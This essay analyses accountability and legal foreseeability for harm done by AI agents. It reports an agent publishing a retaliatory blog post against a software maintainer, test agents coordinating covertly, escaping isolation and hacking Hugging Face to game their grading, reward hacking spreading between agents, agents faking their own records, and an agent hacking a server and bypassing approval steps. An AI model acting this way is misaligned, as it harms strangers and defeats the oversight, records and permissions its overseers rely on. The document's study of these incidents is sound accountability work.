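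Watching an agent more closely may not make its behaviour much easier to predict. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) argues that people who approve an agent's actions one at a time cannot see where each action will lead, and suggests letting users explore simulated outcomes before they decide. A run of successes is also weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. By the same arithmetic as before, a user who has seen an agent complete 20 tasks without a mistake can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 14% of the time.

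Deployers can estimate how often a model will make mistakes without predicting any particular conversation. If an airline puts 300 varied questions about its fares to a chatbot and finds no wrong answers, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided that its passengers ask similar questions. This test takes perhaps a few days of an employee's time, so an airline that skips it cannot easily claim that the mistakes were impossible to foresee.

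The excuse that nobody could have known what a model would do is often true of a particular act during a long task, and of failures that are very rare or that depend on a situation no one had imagined. It is usually false when a developer says it about the rate of a common failure, but a user may have no way of learning that rate unless the developer publishes it. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers include forecasts of such rates in the documents they release with a model, so that others can compare the forecasts with what happens.

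## What changes when AI agents act among strangers

A published forecast holds only while people use the model roughly as they did when the developer made the forecast. That is a fair assumption for a popular chatbot, but a less safe one for an agent that writes to strangers, publishes on the web or works alongside other firms' agents, because the developer did not choose the people and agents it deals with. Such an open setting may only make the existing difficulties of testing larger, in which case more testing would deal with them, or it may also add difficulties that better tests cannot remove.

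### How an open setting differs

Testers can sample only situations they can list or have on record. Anyone testing a coding agent would think to check what it does when a human rejects its code. Few would think of a case in which the agent also runs a blog, the reviewer has left years of comments on the web, and he rejects the code because its author is not human. Each detail is ordinary, but there are too many combinations to test. Twenty features with five possible values each give $5^{20}$ situations, or about 95 trillion. Most features make no difference to the agent's behaviour, so testers can ignore most combinations, but they have to guess which ones. Every test has this problem on a smaller scale, and more realistic simulations reduce it.

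People and other agents also react to what an agent does. Suppose that a shop's agent grants an unauthorised refund only when a customer uses a certain odd phrase, and that one customer in a million does so by chance. A good test would put the failure rate at one in a million. Then somebody discovers the phrase and posts it online, and the next day 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 customers use it, which raises the failure rate to one in ten. The agent has not changed, and the test was accurate for the customers it sampled. By contrast, a die does not land on six more often after gamblers have studied it. In an open setting, the failure rate depends on both the agent and its surroundings, and the agent's own behaviour can change those surroundings.

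Strangers also never agreed to deal with the agent. Heyneman chose to let one negotiate for him and knew which company to complain to, but the people it texted made no such choice. A person who hears from an agent may not know whose it is, or even that it is an agent. This problem has little to do with prediction, since an untraceable agent would leave its victims just as helpless even if it were perfectly predictable. It breaks a different part of the relationship Bovens described, because the forum has questions but no actor to answer them.

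### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and Nguyen and colleagues used what happened next in their diagnosis of that software. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, rejected the code. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his "prejudice", as Willison (2026) recorded in *12th February 2026*. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent complained in the post that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping.

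Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to take part in every contribution because volunteers have to review the code. He had also reserved this task for beginners and spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog and had not read his account.

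The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed remarks to Shambaugh that he had never made. He guessed that the reporters had used an AI tool and that it had invented the remarks when it could not open his blog. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Shambaugh could get this admission because Ars Technica is an identifiable publisher with a reputation. He had nobody to ask about the original attack. MJ Rathbun had a website and an account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, but neither led to a person.

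At first, Shambaugh saw two possible explanations. Somebody might have told the agent to retaliate, or the agent might have got the idea through SOUL.md, the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality. The default version of that file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." He thought the difference mattered little, since either way one person could now harass thousands without anyone being able to trace them. The difference matters more for blame, because a person who orders an attack intends it, but the victim is owed an explanation in both cases.

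Later that month, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published parts of their statement. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and blog often about its work. They described the project as a social experiment and gave the agent little guidance. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack, had not read the post before it appeared, and did not know why the agent had written it.

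The operator also could not say which model had added or altered certain lines in the agent's personality file, such as "Don't stand down". They assumed some of the changes came from the agent's time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If so, other people's agents helped shape how this one treated Shambaugh, and no test of the original file would have revealed their influence.

The operator's ignorance is believable, but it excuses them less than it seems to. They had given the agent a public blog and told it not to consult them, so no human would read the post before it was published. They had also run the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts to keep their personal data from leaking. Since they had thought about how the agent might harm them, they could have thought about how it might harm other people too. They did not explain why they left it running for six days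 after the attack, when they no longer needed foresight to see the harm.

Shambaugh eventually received an account, but only as much as the operator chose to give. An anonymous person can stop answering at any time, and no court can penalize someone it cannot find. The operator volunteered information but was never held to account under Bovens's definition.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI, by contrast, did not intend its agents to meet strangers when it ran ExploitGym in July 2026. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit security flaws in software, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. For the test, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Each agent was to attack a practice target through one specified flaw, and the instructions warned that any other route would count as a failure.

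Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents with these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied them with software. They also found a way onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used this message board and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

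The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected an automatic grader to read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents may therefore have broken into another company to get around a check that did not exist, and a tester would be unlikely to anticipate that.

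OpenAI's report does, however, describe several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages during training and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the software service during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
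| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, tightened access and restarted its security tests |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder but could not tell whose it was |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert, found the link to Hugging Face and made it public |

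One of the outside investigators wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI had less reason to be surprised, because its staff had seen agents escape from the same test two weeks earlier. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says that the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood how significant the agents' messages were. Different employees each knew part of what was happening, which is the problem of many hands inside a single company. The problem would have arisen even if someone without the authority to stop the test had predicted the agents' behaviour perfectly.

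Hugging Face, the victim, knew even less. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model they ran on. The company had already reported the attack to the police and other law enforcement agencies. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer, because neither company suspected that OpenAI was connected to the attack. They established the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of them as stolen. If the agents had hidden their activity better, or if OpenAI had not made contact, Hugging Face might have searched much longer for the source.

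### An inquiry on the company's terms

Once OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, it gave a far fuller account than MJ Rathbun's operator did. It informed Hugging Face, disclosed the incident the next day, shut down the research model behind most of the attack, and published its technical report in August. It also invited Wijk and colleagues to investigate. They spent six days on site and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their written reasoning. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

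OpenAI set limits on the inquiry. The investigators agreed to seven questions and to a period that ended on 13 July, before the agents took over parts of OpenAI's own systems. They could not assess the company's safeguards, its response or how training had produced the behaviour. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The records were so long that the investigators relied on an AI model to read them. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and they noticed that its analysis often took the agents' point of view.

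Readers on the forum LessWrong praised *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* but objected to these terms. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could refuse to invite the same people next time. The investigators acknowledge that they knew a report might discourage companies from allowing outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

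The public learned much more than it would have from OpenAI alone, but Bovens's debating phase is incomplete if the forum may ask only questions its subject has approved. The reader prefers the model of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline wants it to. METR's proposal is less demanding. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. For now, the strongest pressure on OpenAI to answer more questions may come from the courts, since California has sued it over the break-in.

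Nobody had ordered the harm or predicted the particular act in either incident. The explanations still differed greatly in quality because of who was behind the agents. OpenAI had records, staff, a reputation and an address.

### Cheating that spreads

The agents' reasoning suggests that they influenced one another. Redwood Research quotes one that recognised the attack was outside its task but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined in, although at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion to join.

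Experiments can separate influence from prior inclination. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

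Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams whose members could read one another's earlier code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid planted the same cheat in the record and changed only the label to measure its effect. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the decision, 68% still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw the cheats afterwards cheated anyway. A likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. A company that catches cheating should probably delete the cheating code from the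 shared record as well as mark it rejected, though Vaid did not test this.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Influence may not explain all of that gap. If an agent's neighbours copy its cheating, it then has cheating neighbours itself and counts towards the 44% if it cheats again. The experiments with planted labels are better evidence of cause and effect.

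### Why testing one agent would miss this

A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone 10,000 times would get a more precise estimate of its 7% cheating rate but would not learn how it responds to other agents.

Suppose that two models each cheat once in 1,000 tasks when they work alone. A company runs each in a large network where six agents see every piece of work, and each of the six copies a cheat with probability $q$. One cheat then leads to an average of $R = 6q$ more, each of which leads to another $R$. If $R$ is below 1, the expected total is

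$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - R}.$$

If the first model copies 10% of the cheats it sees, $R$ is 0.6 and each original cheat leads to an average of 2.5 cheats in total, including the original. If the second copies 30%, $R$ is 1.8, and the cheating can keep growing until no new agents are left to reach. Real networks would slow the spread somewhat, because neighbours often share neighbours. A test of one agent would give both models the same score, and the developer cannot estimate $q$ without showing one agent another's cheat.

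Vaid's networks were closed settings, in which one researcher chose every agent and wrote every instruction. Developers can therefore test how agents interact, provided they know which agents will meet. In an open setting they usually don't, and Vaid's results varied greatly between models. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% after it saw one accepted cheat, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Results also varied between tasks. When Vaid gave the networks a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

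Small changes in wording mattered even when agents worked alone. Of 68 lone agents that read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. So the experiments show that an agent can behave very differently in a group than alone, but they do not give deployers a cheating rate they could apply to other work.

Some agents try to stop the cheating. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. They were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study of agents that were proving mathematical results. The agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one discovered how to fool the automatic grader, and the trick helped to clear the other 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, some by warning others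 or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. A deployer could give agents a way, such as letting them alert a human who can halt the work.

This kind of spread would also make responsibility harder to assign among strangers. Suppose one firm's agent invents a cheat, a second firm's automatic checker accepts it, and agents from 50 other firms copy it. Each of the 50 firms could truthfully say that its agent behaved well in tests and picked up the habit elsewhere. An investigator could still trace the problem to each firm's choice to let its agent learn from work that no person had checked. But a victim would first have to find out which firms were involved.

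### Identifiers, registers and activity records

Weinstock's dog tags, Arbel and colleagues' certificates and the registers that several writers have proposed would make that search easier, because they would link an agent's identifier to a person or company that must answer for the agent. A record of the agent's activity could then show what it did.

These would have helped Shambaugh. If GitHub had accepted only agents with a registered identifier, he could have sent his complaint to the registrar, which could have passed it to the operator straight away. The registrar could reveal names only to a court, which would protect the privacy of people who run harmless agents without letting those who cause harm hide by staying silent.

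Identifiers would probably have helped Hugging Face less. The agents got in partly with other people's credentials, and an agent that steals an account may steal an identifier too. The register would then point to an innocent person. Hugging Face also could not have relied on the agents to identify themselves while breaking in. Registration works best for agents that use a service openly, as MJ Rathbun did.

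Activity records have different weaknesses. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, from which it could reconstruct what the intruder did but not discover whose it was. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so none of them had a complete picture. Agents can also tamper with records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they studied had faked entries in their own records, although every case they found was a small and obvious trial. Records are therefore safest in a system that the agent cannot write to. Somebody still has to read them, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to study less than a week of activity.

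None of these measures would have let anyone predict what the agents were going to do. MJ Rathbun's operator still could not explain the post after coming forward, and OpenAI took more than five weeks to publish a full report after identifying its agents. A register gives a victim someone to question, which may be enough for compensation under strict liability. But if liability depends on foresight, the operator can still argue that nobody could have expected what the agent did.

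Registration might still make some harm less likely, because operators who expect complaints to reach them have more reason to read what their agents publish. Records that companies share would also help later operators foresee harm. Before February 2026, someone who gave an agent a blog and told it not to ask questions might not have imagined that it would attack a stranger, but operators can now read about what happened to Shambaugh.

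## Whether foreseeing the kind of harm is enough

MJ Rathbun's operator could hardly have known that the agent would write a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh. But they might well have known that an agent with a public blog and orders not to ask questions could publish something harmful about somebody. The difference matters because negligence law generally holds people liable only for harm that a reasonable person in their place would have anticipated. If courts require foresight of the particular act, victims of AI agents will rarely win, but if courts require only knowledge that agents sometimes misbehave, the requirement will exclude almost no claims.

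### Where foresight enters a negligence claim

Someone who sues for negligence has to get through four steps, and foresight plays a different part in each.

| Step | What the claimant must show | What the defendant had to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed the claimant reasonable care | That carelessness could harm someone in the claimant's position |
| Breach | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have | How likely and how serious the harm was, since this determines which precautions were worth taking |
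| Causation | Proper care would probably have prevented the harm | Nothing |
| Loss | The claimant suffered damage that was not too remote from the carelessness | Harm of that kind |

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies these steps to AI. IMDA convened a working group of more than 20 people from the country's legal community to write it. The group points out that the law does not usually require that anyone could have foreseen the *manner* of the harm, meaning the particular way it came about.

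The rule comes from *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963. Workmen had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The boy won because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable.

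Soon afterwards the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* the other way. A factory worker had knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals. His employer could have foreseen a splash, but not that the heat would change the cover's chemistry and make the liquid erupt a minute or two later. The eruption burned a man standing nearby, who lost his claim. In both cases something known to cause burns did so in an unexpected way, but the judges described the explosion in the earlier case as an unusual route to a foreseeable injury, and the eruption as a different kind of accident.

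### How broadly to describe the harm

The choice of description matters even more with AI agents, because they can go wrong in so many ways. Suppose a personal assistant can exceed its authority in 5,000 different ways, each of which happens once in 50 million tasks. Nobody would predict any one of them. But together they happen once in 10,000 tasks, so a company whose customers give the assistant a million tasks should expect about 100 cases. The same event can be described as "this agent will break into this server", which was unforeseeable, or as "agents given hard goals sometimes exceed their authority", which was close to certain.

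A court needs a reason to prefer one description of the harm over another, or it can pick whichever gives the result it wants. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law, provides a reason by limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Suppose a man hands a child a loaded gun and she drops it on her foot, breaking a toe. He is not liable for the broken toe, because the risk that made handing her the gun careless was that she might shoot someone.

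For an AI agent, this means starting from the precaution the company did not take. Suppose each case of overstepping costs a stranger $50,000. A patch that closes one of the 5,000 routes would prevent a tenth of a cent of expected harm per task, so a company could reasonably leave it out. A rule that makes the agent stop for approval before any high-impact action might close most of the routes and prevent nearly $5 of expected harm per task. If the company should have had that rule, it was careless about all those risks together, and it should not matter which one came about.

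The same approach works for an accident discussed in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). In October 2023, after a collision, a driverless car run by Cruise pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging the person along. Its sensors had tracked the pedestrian, but its software had misclassified the collision. Few engineers would have predicted that sequence. But one reason to make a car work out where everyone is before it moves off is that someone may be in its way. If Cruise should have taken that precaution, the dragging was within the risk the precaution guards against.

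### An agent that hacks a server to book a class

The midnight class booking that The Business Times described is the IMDA group's main example. Company Y sells a personal assistant agent that can use a web browser. Its terms state that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users are responsible for them. A user, Alice, gives the agent a link to a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, that contains her personal and credit card details. She tells the agent to ask her before it buys anything, opens sensitive data or takes any other high-impact action.

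One night Alice asks the agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks Z's servers to get the document. The hack causes further downtime, which loses Z money. The agent also accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. According to the agent's written reasoning, it would have asked Alice first if she had been awake.

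The victims' first difficulty is showing that the companies owed them a duty of care. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies could foreseeably cause damage. But Singapore's courts also require a sufficiently close relationship between the company and the victim, and the model's developer may never have heard of Z. A duty to everybody an agent might affect would be almost a duty to the whole world. In favor of a duty, these companies intend people to use their products on a large scale, and customers already expect them to fix security flaws.

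At the next step, the group looked at what each party controlled.

| Party | What it could have done | Why its fault is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose remaining weaknesses | It cannot anticipate every use of a general model |
| Maker of the browser tool | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool correctly carried out the clicks that the agent chose |
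| Company Y | Test whether the agent obeys users and the law, and build in approval steps | Safeguards for general-purpose agents are still imperfect |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, and watch what it does | She did tell it, and constant watching defeats the purpose of an assistant |
| Cloud provider Z | Defend its servers against agents | It had industry-standard security |

The group thought everyone might have taken reasonable care, in which case nobody is liable for negligence and the victims bear their own losses. Foreseeing the kind of harm is therefore not enough to make a company liable. The victim must also identify a reasonable precaution the company failed to take and show that it would probably have prevented the harm. A hack may be harder to block than a payment because it can consist of the same clicks and keystrokes as ordinary browsing.

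The harm may also be too remote, since a hack is arguably an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" from booking a class. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave in unexpected ways, so the companies and users had foreseen and accepted the risk. Others objected that this does not identify any particular type of harm. The discussion paper also gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. One view was that its owner could foresee financial losses, if only from bad trades, and that theft was just another way of causing them. That argument seems too easy, because "financial loss" covers most of what an agent could do wrong, and a client who risks money on trades is in a very different position from a stranger whose money is stolen.

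A real incident from the group's discussions suggests a more useful description. An AI agent had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step and put the change into production. Alice's agent also met an obstacle, could not reach the person in charge and found its own way past it. Company Y could have tested for this by making a document unavailable and leaving the agent's questions unanswered. It would not have predicted an attack on Z from this test, but it might well have learned that the agent did not reliably wait for permission.

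Y would also find it harder to claim surprise because it warned Alice of unexpected actions in its own terms, which shows that it anticipated them. The warning may affect what Y owes Alice, but Z and its other customers never agreed to it.

### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Alice had much less chance than Y of discovering the problem. This imbalance is central to Rane's argument in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. She argues that ordinary people cannot foresee how AI will misbehave, whereas developers could often find out with enough time and money but have little incentive to look.

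People usually predict one another by imagining what the other person thinks and wants. This habit misleads them when they apply it to a program that writes like a person. Rane cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine and stocked it with tungsten cubes, which a human manager would be unlikely to do. The evidence that users predict a chatbot's behavior badly even after reading its instructions supports her view.

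Developers have an incentive not to test for dangers, because if a test reveals one and the developer releases the model without fixing it, a claimant can use the result against the developer. A developer that never ran the test can say it did not know about the danger. A court may find that it should have known, but the claimant then has to show what the test would have found, usually without access to the model.

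Rane proposes four presumptions, which are starting assumptions that evidence can overturn. Regulators should assume that:

- people will mistakenly credit AI with human qualities, so developers must test how people respond to it;
- developers need incentives to test for safety and share the results.

Courts should assume that:

- AI behaves differently from people and less predictably;
- AI should not be used for decisions that could seriously harm someone.

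A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough studies of its model's behaviour, letting independent testers try a representative range of real uses, giving them the data and code to check the results, and having any new use reviewed. It could show trade secrets to trusted testers in confidence. The aim is to leave developers worse off if they withhold information than if they disclose it.

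Rane applies this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the software had not learned to expect. Under her presumptions, the pedestrian would not have to anticipate that mistake, and Uber would have to show what it had tested. Rane asks whether a company could excuse itself by saying it did not know that its car was dangerous to jaywalkers, or even to red-headed jaywalkers. Here too, it helps to start from the precaution, which is that a car should stop for anyone in the road. Nobody would think of testing by hair colour, but a company that neglected this precaution could not use the victim's hair colour to escape liability.

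The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all release reports with safety results alongside major models, although they choose what to include. Her claim that they do not publish tests of how their models could go wrong is therefore too bleak. The presumption against using AI where it could do serious harm is also very broad. It would initially count against a cancer-screening system that makes fewer mistakes than radiologists, and patients could miss out on more accurate screening while the hospital gathered evidence.

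One of Rane's conditions also requires a developer to describe the "full scope" of an agent's behaviour, which no developer can do for a general-purpose agent. A court would have to decide how much testing was enough, which is again a question about reasonable care. The presumptions still improve the victim's position, because the party with the model and the test records would have to answer that question first.

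### Finding where the agent left its task

A presumption against developers does not settle how much of the fault belongs to the user, the deployer or the maker of a tool. Yao raises this objection to arguments from general foresight. He accepts that people can foresee AI failures as a class, and that this helps establish a duty of care. But the developer, the deployer and perhaps Alice could all have known that agents sometimes overstep, so that knowledge does not show how much each is at fault.

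Yao would have the court examine the log of the interaction and ask four questions about the step that did the harm:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting a stranger?

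In the IMDA example, Alice set the goal of booking a class, and the log links that goal to the hack because the agent needed her details to book. The hack was outside the agent's permissions and the agent did not ask first, so the hack was an unauthorised means to an authorised end. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is not usually liable for the contractor's methods, so Alice would not be liable unless she controlled or knowingly approved the hack. Attention would turn to the companies that let the agent take such a step without confirmation.

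Sometimes the harm has no connection to the user's goal. The IMDA group mentions an agent that diverted a company's computing power to mine cryptocurrency. If the agent's log showed no link between the mining and its assigned work, Yao would compare it to an employee on a "frolic", the law's term for abandoning the job to pursue something else. An employer is not liable for what an employee does on a frolic. By analogy, the user would not be liable for the mining, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design that let the agent abandon its task.

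Under Yao's scheme, an act unrelated to the agent's task strengthens the victim's claim, because the drift is itself the defect, whereas in ordinary negligence a stranger act weakens the claim. That would help victims who lose under the foreseeability test. But the analogy to an employee on a frolic explains only why the user is not liable. Such an employee has to pay for the damage himself, which an AI agent cannot do, so the developer's liability must come from product law. Mukherjee and Chang note that American courts have often refused to treat software as a product, though one recently let a product liability claim against a chatbot company proceed.

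The MJ Rathbun incident shows that a single case can fall into more than one category. In Yao's analysis, the operator authorised the agent to fix bugs and blog about its work, the agent drifted when it turned Shambaugh's rejection into a personal attack, and it then published the post without review. Most of the operator's responsibility would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs.

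The method works only if the log is complete and accurate. An agent's stated subgoals may not describe what led to its actions, and the company that keeps the log may also have the most to lose from it. Yao therefore wants courts to hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled the logging. He would also judge developers by whether they built in confirmation before high-risk steps, clear signs of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court can verify these features without understanding the model's weights. They do not guarantee safety, though, and Yao acknowledges that users may come to click "approve" out of habit.

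### When the system predicted the danger

A log may contain the system's own estimates of risk. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use these as evidence of what a developer could have foreseen. This is part of a method they call operational agency, which uses an AI system's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the people behind it, without treating the system as a person.

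Many commercial systems already score their outputs for possible harm or record warnings. Mukherjee and Chang compare these scores and warnings to a drug company's trial data. A company whose own trials predicted a side effect cannot call it unforeseeable, and they argue that a developer should not be able to ignore its system's warnings either.

The timing of a warning matters a lot. If Y's logs had recorded attempted break-ins during 300 earlier tasks, Y would have known about the danger before Alice asked for anything. A warning that first appeared seconds before the hack would not show that Y could have foreseen the hack when it released the product, but it might show that Y had missed a precaution. Alice's agent described the hack as a high-impact action in its reasoning, so a separate program could have looked for such statements and paused the agent.

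Courts would also need to see the false alarms. Suppose that a system flags one task in 50 and that one task in 10,000 causes $50,000 of harm. The system then gives 200 warnings for every harmful task, and at least 199 of them are false alarms. The one true warning will look damning in court. Stopping for all 200 would still have been worthwhile if each pause cost less than $250. That is a better test than whether the true warning looks obvious in hindsight.

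Mukherjee and Chang go further and suggest that developers may be responsible for knowing about risks described in their training data. This seems too broad, because it would make nearly everything foreseeable. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every kind of accident, and no employee has read them all.

### What a jury decided about Tesla

The best-known American verdict on these questions concerns a driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

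Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025), but in August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Rane's figure of $329 million also appears to include McGee's share of the compensation.

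The jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on McGee but rejected the idea that his carelessness excused Tesla altogether. Rane is therefore only partly right to take the verdict as a sign that juries are unconvinced when AI companies blame users. Nobody at Tesla could have predicted that McGee would drop his phone near that junction, but the company could easily foresee that some drivers would be distracted. This makes the case weaker evidence about AI agents, whose makers may dispute whether they could foresee the kind of harm at all. The case does show why records matter. According to Rane, the defence long maintained that it did not have the data that would explain the crash, and the claimants eventually hired a forensic expert to recover it.

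The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and describes a brief in which a business coalition argues that the verdict wrongly requires carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

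The argument about standard features could matter for AI agents, which have few settled standards. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, about tugboats without working radios to receive storm warnings. Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If courts followed industry custom instead, a developer could defend leaving out an approval step by pointing out that its competitors also had none.

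### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The outcome may depend on how the court describes the attack. OpenAI could argue that nobody would have expected agents to break into another company to find out how a test was scored. California could answer that the test was meant to measure whether agents could exploit security flaws, and that agents had escaped from it about two weeks earlier.

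California's description seems better. Developers isolate agents during a hacking test because the agents might otherwise hack somebody, so Hugging Face suffered the kind of harm that the precaution was meant to prevent. The agents' motive is part of the manner in which the harm occurred. OpenAI may have a better argument that it did not breach its duty of care, since it tried to isolate the agents and told them not to use other routes. The court would then have to decide whether those measures were still reasonable after the earlier escape. OpenAI could dispute all of this despite California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy.

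### How one incident affects the next case

Courts judge foresight by what people could have known when they acted. The employer in the vat case won because nobody knew at the time that the cover would react to the heat. A factory owner who used the same covers after reading about the accident could not have relied on that defence.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers in early cases like this often said they had not known that AI could make things up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes how professional guidance has weakened this excuse since 2024 by telling lawyers to learn the technology's limits before they use it. Checking every citation catches all the invented cases, so a lawyer does not need to predict which ones a chatbot will invent.

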